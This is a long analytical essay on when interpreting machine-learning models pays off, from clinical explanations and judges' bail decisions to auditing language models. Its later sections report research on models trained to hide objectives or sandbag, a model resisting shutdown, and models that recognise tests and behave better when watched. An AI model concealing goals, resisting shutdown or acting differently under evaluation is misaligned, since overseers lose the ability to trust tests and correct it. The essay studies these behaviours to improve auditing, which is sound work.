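There is little direct evidence on how language models affect the time clinicians take. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, could pool only three results comparing clinicians' time with and without a model. The average difference was 0.4 minutes, with an uncertainty range from about four minutes saved to five lost. These results cover the use of the model as a whole, and the extra time added by making clinicians answer first has not been measured.

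### Developers and auditors as the users

Supporters of explanation research can reply that these experiments tested the wrong users. A developer can study explanations of thousands of cases, rerun the model and repair it, and each repair benefits every later patient. Each clinician in the Michigan study saw only three biased predictions, perhaps too few to reveal a pattern. A developer who sorted a thousand heat maps by the patient's age would have had a much better chance of noticing the highlighted bones. Even critics of bedside explanations, such as Ghassemi and colleagues, accept this use.

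Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence for the reply. They read the model's multipliers, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed their misleading apartments accordingly. The multipliers let them predict the error, even though seeing the same information made ordinary users worse at catching it. The researchers add that predicting the error would have been harder with a black box.

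Explanations also led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them, according to research cited by Bansal and colleagues. Haag left out explanations meant for developers, so the small average effect he found doesn't measure their value. People with a legal right to reasons also need explanations, whether or not these improve a loan officer's decisions.

### A trial that would settle the question

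A decisive trial would show all clinicians a prediction with its confidence level and randomly assign them to also see a real explanation, a fake one taken from another patient, or no explanation. The fake explanations would show how much of any effect came from persuasion alone. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar small test, in which researchers shuffled a dosing model's explanations in ten cases without telling the clinicians.

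*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result, the final decision, the time taken and the consequences for patients. But asking for a first decision may reduce over-reliance, as it seems to have done in the apartment study. The trial should therefore ask only a random half of each group for a first decision, which would also show how much time the extra step takes.

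Testing whether explanations help clinicians resist wrong predictions takes many patients, because wrong predictions are scarce. If clinicians who start with the right answer resist a wrong prediction 60% of the time, detecting a rise to 70% would take about 360 such cases in each group. If the model is wrong about one patient in ten, and clinicians start out right on three quarters of those, each group would need about 4,800 patients, and more if the same clinicians decide many of the cases. Researchers could reduce this number by planting wrong predictions in the records of past patients, where a bad decision harms nobody.

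A second stage on real wards would have to follow, because a model's accuracy can depend on who operates the equipment. When 20 people scanned the same five patients in a thyroid study, the model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. If clinicians shown real explanations accepted more correct predictions and rejected more wrong ones than clinicians shown fake ones, and their patients did better, hospitals would have good reason to show clinicians explanations. If real and fake explanations worked equally well, hospitals could stop showing them to clinicians and leave them to the developers.

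## Whether interpreting accurate models yields new knowledge

A scientist might want to understand an accurate model even if no doctor or lender will use it. If a black-box model and a theory start from the same inputs and the black box predicts new cases better, the inputs must contain a pattern that the theory leaves out. On this argument, the accuracy gain measures how much the theory misses, and interpreting the black box is a way to find out what it misses. Breiman's reason for putting accuracy first is similar.

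### Measuring what a theory leaves out

A theory's error doesn't show by itself how much the theory misses, because some of the error may be noise. A rule that is right 55% of the time would be impressive if it predicted share prices and useless if it predicted the movement of the planets. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, therefore asked how close a theory comes to the best possible prediction from the same inputs. They called this its completeness. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define it as a ratio:

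completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a simple baseline, such as guessing at random. Suppose the baseline is wrong 40% of the time, the theory 30% and the best predictor 20%. The theory removes 10 points of error and the best predictor removes 20, so the theory's completeness is one half. Better theories could remove another 10 points with the same inputs, but removing the remaining 20 would require new inputs.

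Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best achievable error using experiments in which many people faced the same few situations. They used a lookup table, which predicts the average or most common response recorded for each situation. With enough responses per situation, no other rule based on the same inputs can do much better. The accompanying table shows three of their results. The first and third rows give squared errors, and the second gives the share of wrong predictions.

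| What the theory predicts | Naive error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cash value people put on a lottery | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| People's first move in an unfamiliar game | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| The last of eight invented coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The lottery theory, which allows for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains, left so little error to remove that interpreting a black box would have been almost pointless. The coin-flip theory left much more room for improvement. It assumed that volunteers trying to invent random-looking sequences avoided long runs of heads or tails, and it captured only a seventh of what was predictable. Simply counting the heads among the first seven flips captured 59%. The researchers found this by testing a simple candidate, without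 interpreting a black box, so a low ratio can be useful just as a reason to keep looking.

The same ratio can be calculated for readable models of tabular data, with the best black box's AUC as the best achievable and 0.5, the AUC of guessing, as the baseline. On the coupon data, the readable model achieved 87% of the black box's improvement over guessing. On the data about trouble repaying debts, it achieved more than 99%, so a scientist would have little to discover inside a black box trained on that data.

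Completeness depends on which situations the experimenters chose. The theory of first moves was 68% complete on one set of games but 97% on games where one move was clearly attractive. Lookup tables also fail on most data from outside the lab, where hardly any two cases are identical. For such data, researchers use a flexible algorithm to approximate the best predictor (Liang 2025, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*). If the algorithm falls short, the theory looks more complete than it is. In the example above, a true minimum error of 10% would lower the theory's completeness from one half to one third. With that caveat, Liang lists several economic theories that were nearly complete on their data, including theories of risky choice and of cooperation in repeated games.

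A theory can also get a high ratio because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends reporting a theory's completeness together with how many patterns it rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) scores a theory on the whole range of predictions it allows, whereas the original measure scores only the theory's best-fitting version. The lookup table is an extreme case, since its 128 rows for the coin flips are 100% complete by definition but don't explain why people expect tails after several heads.

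### Judges and defendants' faces

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) worked from a prediction to a finding. They studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide which defendants to jail before trial. By law, the judges must consider the risk that a defendant will flee or be arrested again. The data covered 51,751 arrests, and the judges jailed about 23% of the defendants.

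A model that used the police photograph along with the charge, criminal record, age and gender predicted the judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.780. A neural network given only the photograph scored 0.625, which is weak but still 45% of the full model's improvement over guessing. Measured by R², the photograph accounted for about 27% of the predictable variation in the decisions.

The researchers then checked whether the network had just rediscovered what psychologists already knew. Gender, age, race, skin tone and impressions such as trustworthiness predicted the judges' decisions with an R² of 0.016, compared with 0.033 for the network. If the network is treated as the best possible predictor, the known features explained about half of the predictable variation in the decisions.

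To find what was missing, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a program that generates artificial faces. They gradually altered each face to raise the network's predicted chance of jail, in one example from 13% to 41%. Then they showed 54 people pairs of these faces and asked which defendant was more likely to be jailed. People started near chance and were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% described how well groomed the person was. The researchers repeated the procedure with a network trained on defendants matched for grooming, and this time many people noticed how full the face was.

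A separate group rated the real photographs for both features. Defendants one standard deviation better groomed were 2.0 percentage points less likely to be jailed, and those with fuller faces were 2.8 points less likely. Using outsiders to name and rate the features was a sensible precaution, since researchers can easily see what they hope to see in ambiguous pictures. Ludwig and Mullainathan also set aside 19,009 cases until the journal had accepted the paper, and found similar results in them.

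The study revealed something about judges but left most of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained. Adding the two features, together with ordinary people's guesses about the judges, raised the R² for the judges' decisions to 0.022, about two thirds of the network's. But all the named features and guesses accounted for only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, up from 22% without the two new features.

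The features seem to be fairly new to people who work in the courts. The researchers asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what drives judges' decisions, and race was the only aspect of appearance they mentioned. After looking at photographs, a few brought up grooming. Their guesses about who was jailed were about as accurate as the network's predictions, and combining the two roughly doubled the R². The guesses and the predictions were evidently based on partly different information in the faces.

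None of this proves that judges react to grooming or full faces. Untidy defendants might be more likely to have an untreated mental illness, for example, and judges might be responding to that. Ludwig and Mullainathan adjusted for mental health and social status, but measured both by asking strangers to assess the photographs, a poor substitute for records. Their better evidence is an experiment in which volunteers played the judge. The researchers randomly altered the faces and randomly assigned the criminal records, and the volunteers were more likely to jail people who looked less groomed or had thinner faces. This establishes an effect on volunteers looking at pictures, but as the researchers say, only a field experiment could settle the matter for real judges.

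### Choices in psychology experiments

People's choices are inconsistent, so when someone does something that a theory didn't predict, the theory may be wrong or the choice may be noise. In 2020, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed a method called scientific regret minimization for telling these apart. Suppose a theory predicts that shoppers buy whichever product more reviewers liked, and one shopper buys the other product. If an accurate black box gave that purchase a 50% chance, the choice may be noise. If it gave the purchase a 90% chance, the theory has probably missed something. Researchers can collect many cases of the second kind, look for what they have in common and revise the theory. They might find that shoppers give more weight to a reviewer with a good record.

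In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained the language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments. They used the predictions of the resulting black-box model, also called Centaur, to find choices that a readable psychological model had failed to predict. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports Centaur's accuracy on a task that separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was last rewarded. Its average log loss was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. This is like giving a person's actual choice a typical probability of 60% instead of 50%. When Centaur performed the task itself, it produced a mix of planning and repeating similar to that of human participants.

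*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour and not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced them. This is a good reason not to call Centaur a theory of the mind, but a weaker objection to using it to check one, since the readable model supplies the mechanism and Centaur only has to predict well. Still, if the experiments in the training data share some quirk of design, Centaur may learn it, and researchers who revise their theory to match the quirk will be explaining how the experiments were designed instead of how people think.

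### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players might not know, and chose positions that illustrated those concepts. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts, and all improved at solving the positions.

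The result suggests that people can learn the concepts, but it comes from only four players. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. Practice on any difficult positions would probably make that more likely. The evidence would be stronger if AlphaZero's concepts helped players more than the same amount of practice on other hard positions, or helped them win games.

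Because chess has known rules, a player who doubts AlphaZero's advice can test it by analysing the position or playing it out. It is therefore a short step from explaining the model to learning something about chess. The study of judges had no equivalent test, because researchers cannot repeat a court hearing with the same defendant looking tidier.

### Alzheimer's disease and fragments of DNA

The biomedical case involves Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and methylation, the chemical marks that help control genes. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that the model detects Alzheimer's disease with high accuracy from the short pieces of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire, the start-up whose work on neurons featured in the debate over superposition, then tried to find out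 how the model detects the disease.

In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire used probes and found that the model's activations contained information about both methylation and fragment length. The team then used a sparse autoencoder to find out which information the diagnosis relied on. Nine features accounted for most of the model's diagnostic performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the team because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation. Researchers were already using fragment length to look for cancer, but according to Goodfire nobody had studied it systematically in Alzheimer's.

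The team then tested the idea without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in all, and kept the 11 that most reliably separated patients from healthy people. They fitted a logistic regression to data from 81 people in Oxford and tested it on 25 people from another group of patients and volunteers.

| Inputs | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
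|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three kinds of input on its own, but with only 25 people the intervals overlap widely, and its true AUC could be anywhere from close to guessing to close to perfect. The combined model could not detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which is some evidence that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's.

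A test on a second group of people partly confirms the finding, but the same team ran it. Goodfire says larger tests are under way. It also accepts that interpretation shows what drives a model's predictions, not whether that reflects the disease. For instance, the fragments might differ only because patients' blood waited longer in the laboratory than healthy people's blood. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, but the company sells this kind of analysis. On this evidence, the result is better described as a promising hypothesis.

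### Why extra accuracy may not be a discovery

The argument that a gain measures ignorance assumes that the black box and the theory have the same information. This assumption fails when information about the test cases leaks into the training data. Ludwig and Mullainathan's original records contained 81,166 arrests but only 42,353 people. If a person's arrests had been split between the training and test sets, the network could have matched the face and repeated the earlier decision. It would have looked more accurate without learning anything about what judges notice. The researchers prevented this by keeping all of a person's arrests in the same set.

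The gain could also come from a proxy, like the word "portable" on the chest X-rays. Interpretation can expose a proxy like that, but one that could pass for a biological signal, such as fragment length, is much harder to recognise.

The missing pattern may also have no short description. A theory is useful partly because people can apply it to new situations. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that someone who learns that skin colour affects jailing can ask whether it also affects policing, but wouldn't get such a question from a list of defendants whom a network rates as likely to be jailed. The unexplained 73% of their network's output might contain several more features that people could name, or thousands of weak ones that nobody could name. Their method can't produce a concept that its human participants don't already have.

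Even a correct and short explanation may describe only one of the many equally accurate models in a Rashomon set. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen, Rudin and colleagues studied 22,361 bail decisions in the Texas county that includes Houston. They found 1,188 small decision trees that matched one judge's decisions about equally well. Because these trees can rely on different variables, the team averaged each variable's importance over all of them. Age, earlier warrants and certain types of crime mattered for judges in general, but the other important variables differed greatly from one judge to the next.

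This objection applies to the morphed faces, since everyone who named grooming was looking at pictures altered to suit one network. Their agreement shows that the pictures conveyed something consistent about that network, but not that an equally accurate network would have led them to the same feature. The finding still holds because the later ratings of real photographs link grooming to the judges' actual decisions without relying on the network.

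Readable models can also lead to discoveries. Manchanda and colleagues looked for decisions that none of a judge's good decision trees could predict, which made up 2% to 33% of each judge's cases. They read the files for a sample of these and found an explanation every time: a recording error, a charge in another county, or a detail missing from the data. Most files probably contain some unusual detail, so a comparison with the files of predictable cases would strengthen the result. Still, the researchers learned from the simple models' failures which information to collect next. After they removed the unpredictable decisions, small trees matched 75% to 100% of each judge's remaining decisions. This accuracy is less impressive because judges refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would also have done well.

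### How much of the work interpretation did

In the study of judges, interpretation reduced an opaque network to two features that people could rate. Those ratings correlated with real decisions, and an experiment on volunteers gave some evidence that the link was causal, but the decisive experiment on judges had not been done. In the Alzheimer's study, interpretation identified fragment length among many possible signals. Researchers tested it with an ordinary logistic regression, but laboratory work was still needed to show whether the disease changes the fragments. Interpretation contributed most in chess, where the rules are known and players can check an idea at the board.

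Choosing what to test can be valuable even though it proves nothing. Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments, and one in a hundred of the ideas it might test is true. If it chooses at random, it should expect 0.1 discoveries. If interpreting a model produces a list of ideas of which one in five is true, it should expect two discoveries from the same number of experiments. But we can't tell from these studies whether the real figure is one in five or one in fifty, because researchers are less likely to publish interpretations that led to no discovery.

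The benefit also depends on the kind of data. Ludwig and Mullainathan expect their method to add little when the inputs are a few familiar variables, because people chose those variables with hypotheses already in mind. They expect more from photographs, text, recordings and other data that nobody collected to test a theory. Black boxes also tend to gain more accuracy on such data, so the prospect of new knowledge is a much stronger reason to study image, language and DNA models than credit-scoring models.

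## Whether interpretation finds faults that testing misses

Unlike scientists, who interpret models to learn about the world, engineers interpret them to find faults. Engineers can also test a model without understanding it, so interpretation is worthwhile for them only if it finds faults that tests miss, or finds faults sooner or with fewer resources.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

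They were worried because another method had learned, from the same kind of data, a rule that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. The method was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. Although the project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger to anyone with pneumonia, Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

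An ordinary test could not reveal the problem, because the patients in the test set had received the same care. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they go to intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is accurate on the test set, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the 25% figure. A model that predicted 25% would look far too pessimistic on the test set. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that models score better on the test set when they learn such patterns. Validation at a second hospital would not help if that hospital also treated asthma as an emergency. A randomised trial could show the harm, but only by sending some asthmatic patients home.

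The asthma pattern was a fault only because of how the hospitals planned to use the model. An insurer estimating its costs wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and Caruana points out that the insurer's predictions would be more accurate with the pattern included.

Someone with access to the network could have found the fault without looking inside it, by copying a patient's record, changing the asthma entry and seeing the predicted risk fall, but only if they had thought to check asthma. Repeating the check for every input would have produced something close to partial dependence curves, which people usually count as an explanation.

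Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with ten pair terms to records of 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest. It had also learned the asthma pattern, and its curves showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The model also gave a lower risk to patients without a recorded result for one blood test, which suggests that doctors tended not to order it for people who looked healthy. An odd curve for heart rate led the researchers to discover that the data recorded every normal heart rate as zero.

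The researchers could repair the model by setting its asthma term to zero or redrawing it. Deleting the asthma column before training is less reliable because a model can learn the same pattern from other inputs correlated with asthma, as Caruana told *Communications of the ACM*. Redrawing the term requires medical knowledge, since the records contain little information about asthmatic patients who went without prompt treatment.

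Researchers found the fault by reading a list of rules and found it again by reading a GAM. Nobody explained the neural network, so this case supports Rudin's position more directly than it supports explaining black boxes, though people often cite it for the latter. The GAM was also about as accurate as the old networks, so there was little reason to keep a black box.

The case still supports explaining the network itself. The rules exposed the asthma pattern but not the one for chest pain, which Caruana believes the network had also learned. A readable model can reveal a black box's faults only if it shares them. The researchers knew how to remove the asthma pattern, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. They worried, for example, that it might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective. A curve for each of the network's inputs might have shown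 whether it had.

### Searching for planted faults in language models

Language models have no readable equivalent, so auditors must either test them or look inside. Researchers compare the two approaches by planting a fault in a model and seeing which auditors find it. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model that it had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Three teams found the hidden objective. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), AI agents repeated the exercise. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to their success, but outside auditors rarely have access to either.

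One planted fault is little evidence about audits in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Further training, milder for some models and stronger for others, taught them not to admit the behaviour when asked.

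The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could talk to the model under investigation and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The table shows its average success rate with some of the tools.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
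| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automatic tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools each use a second AI model to write many different prompts, so the investigator doesn't have to think of them. None of the three looks inside the model being tested. Tools that read or alter activations helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

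A sparse autoencoder did help with one group of models, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law came up. The investigator discovered this in 1 run out of 16 through conversation alone, and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that supply varied prompts. No tool that used activations helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The investigator found this favouritism in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 when it had the models write the user's messages, because they invented users from Anthropic.

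These scores depend on the investigator as well as the tool. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed a feature related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have used the clue better. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models. Interpretation may therefore do better on some kinds of fault than the average scores suggest.

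Simple methods have also settled questions about models with no planted fault. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described a model that had resisted shutdown. His team read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model seemed to treat some maths problems as work it had to finish first. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped resisting. They had planned to use more advanced methods but didn't need them.

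### Hidden rules with true and false explanations

Reading a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning reflects what the model does. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to a model's internals adds when its stated reasons are true, false or absent. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no, each according to its own hidden decision tree. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and decide whether to buy it using a tree that depended on only one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give the true reason with their answers, a third to give a false reason based on facts the tree ignored, and a third to give only the answer.

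Each investigator saw a model's answers in ten randomly chosen cases and had to predict its answers in the other 90. Some investigators also saw the model's stated reasons or the output of an interpretability tool for the same ten cases. Two commercial language models served as the investigator, one working out a rule from the ten cases and the other applying it to the other 90.

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on what such a tool can add:

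0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc is the highest accuracy anyone could reach with the listed information. D is the set of observed answers, V is the model's stated reasons, and W is the tool's output. X is a new case and Y is the model's answer to it. The conditional mutual information, I, is how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If it is zero, the tool adds nothing. If it is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

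This makes Shen's argument for testing more precise. Someone who could run the model on every possible case would already know every answer, so internal access would not help them predict its behaviour, and *I* would be zero. It might help someone who had only ten answers. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, give or take about two points.

| Information or method | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
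|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Answers and stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Answers and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Answers and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Answers and autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Answers and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Search for trees that fit the answers | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradients measure how much the model's preference for yes over no would change if the text describing each fact changed slightly, and RelP refines this method. Circuit tracing is meant to follow the features that lead to an answer. When the model's stated reasons were true, investigators who read them did better than those who used any internal tool. When the reasons were false or absent, investigators who used RelP did about four or five points better than those who saw only the answers. Autoencoder features and circuit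 tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues found out why by checking what the tools' scores depended on. RelP's scores depended mostly on whether the tree used a fact, while those of most of the other tools depended more on which fact it was, whether or not it affected the decision. This made RelP much better at identifying the right facts than at recovering the full rule, which also requires exact thresholds. With trees that used four facts, every method was right only about 57% to 61% of the time.

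The last row of the table weakens the case for internal access. It shows a program that, without looking inside the model, searched for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote. When the models gave false reasons, the program came within 0.2 points of RelP. It had the advantage of knowing that the hidden rule was a tree, but its score still suggests that some of RelP's gain came from compensating for investigators who used the answers badly. The proven limit applies to an ideal investigator, who wouldn't have that problem.

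RelP's lead over the answers alone was about ten points when investigators saw only three answers, and it shrank as they saw more. The investigators also couldn't choose their cases. An auditor who could change only a car's colour would learn directly whether colour mattered, so this design probably overstates what internal access would add in practice.

In another respect, the design puts autoencoders at a disadvantage, because investigators who already have a list of all ten facts don't need a tool that suggests unexpected concepts. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail on such a simple task are unlikely to succeed in harder audits. That worry is reasonable when the tools are used to predict decisions, but it applies less when they are used to generate ideas.

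### When a model recognises the test

Suppose a language model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. It will then misbehave in only 1% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise, but it would stay near 1%.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in 2025, often detected when it was being tested (Fortune, 2025). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, and attributes this to the model recognising the tests.

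Anthropic's researchers looked for the cause in the model's activations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

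Nanda describes a very simple method. The researchers recorded the model's activations for one prompt about being tested and another about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference between the two from the model's activations and ran the tests again. Nanda contrasts this method with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, which contributed nothing here.

This is better evidence for interpretation than the planted faults, because the model was a commercial product and its test results had looked excellent. But the researchers could have suspected a problem from the model's remarks about being tested, without access to its activations. It is also hard to tell whether altering the activations reveals how a model would normally behave or changes that behaviour. In AuditBench, models that investigators had altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have.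 Altering the activations by the same amount in random directions would help distinguish these possibilities.

How much recognising tests improved Sonnet 4.5's safety results is also disputed. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it was not the main reason for the improvement, since the model also did better in situations it could not have distinguished from real use. Anthropic was more cautious about Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by Willison, it declined to publish full results for three extreme scenarios because the model often said it was being tested and probably recognised the other cases silently. Testers therefore can't solve the problem by discarding cases where a model mentions the test.

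Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its published report on the model's abilities and safety, states that the model's output included claims that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models' output did. Its internal representations also seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. That is reassuring about this model, but if a later model behaved better in tests than in real use, its test results would be misleading. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures both models' ability to tell tests from real use and their tendency to sabotage safety research.

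### What a clean result is worth

Nanda used to share Amodei's hope that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in advanced AI, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he argues that researchers can find evidence of deception inside a model but would struggle to prove that there is none. Even understanding 99% of a network would not rule out deception that depended on the remaining 1%. A commenter on the essay adds that existing explanations cover only small parts of a model and account for at most 20% to 50% of those parts.

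An audit that finds nothing is still some evidence that a model has no hidden fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and an audit finds 58% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. If the audit finds only 22% of faults, which was the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls to about 8%. Auditors can measure their success rate only on faults that somebody planted, so they don't know the rate for natural faults.

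Nanda doesn't conclude that researchers should abandon interpretability. He thinks no method, including testing, can make people highly confident that a very advanced system is safe, and recommends combining several imperfect ones. Interpretability could provide what he calls "de-correlated signal", meaning that it might catch some of the faults that other checks miss. How much this helps depends on how far the misses overlap:

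P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of faulty models that each check misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of faulty models and an internal check misses 50%. The tests alone would miss 200 out of 1,000 faulty models.

| Correlation between misses | Faulty models that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 50 |
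| 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 200 |

If the internal check's misses are independent of the tests' misses, adding the check halves the number of undetected faulty models, even though it is much less reliable than the tests. If the correlation between the misses is 0.5, the check finds nothing that the tests missed. A second set of behavioural tests might also miss only 20% of faulty models, but its misses could have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the first set. The two sets together would then miss 168 of 1,000 faulty models, compared with 100 for the first set and an independent internal check, so adding the internal check would be better.

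The extra check also produces false alarms. If only 10 models in 1,000 are faulty, the tests find eight of them and an independent internal check finds one of the other two. If the internal check also wrongly flags 5% of the sound models, auditors would have to investigate about 50 false alarms to find that one additional fault. This might be worthwhile for a few very powerful models, but probably not for every model that a bank or hospital uses.

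AuditBench provides some evidence about how often different testing methods miss the same faults. Investigators with transcripts from Petri identified models that deferred to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for investigators who could only converse with the models. But when the models had a hidden concern for animal welfare, investigators with transcripts identified it in 37 runs, compared with 60 for those with only conversation. Auditors can therefore get partly independent checks by using different kinds of behavioural test, without looking inside the model.

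Behavioural tests could still all fail at once if a model detects that it is being tested. A commenter on Nanda's essay points out that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, no analysis of those answers can tell them apart. Another commenter suspects that audits of planted faults overstate how well testing works, because companies put much more effort than researchers do into training a model to sound agreeable. Internal checks may fail in the same cases, especially if developers have trained the model to pass them. To measure how much internal checks add, researchers could run both kinds of check on the same faulty models, including some that detect tests, and count the faults that both miss.

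## When the research pays, and what agenda follows

Searching for a fault that tests miss is worthwhile only if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort and money it takes. The alternative also matters, because anyone who looks at a readable model might see the same fault.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year must choose between a black-box model and a readable one. All figures here are invented and cover one year. The black box's error rate is one percentage point lower, so it makes 1,000 fewer errors. Each error costs $1,000, so the accuracy gain is worth $1 million. Each model has a 10% chance of containing a fault that ordinary testing missed. The fault would cost $20 million, so the expected loss from it is $2 million.

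Research into explaining the black box costs $0.4 million. It also does $0.2 million of harm, because some staff trust explained predictions too much. If q is the chance that the research finds the fault in time to fix it, the net benefit in millions of dollars is

2q − 0.4 − 0.2

The research breaks even when q is 30%.

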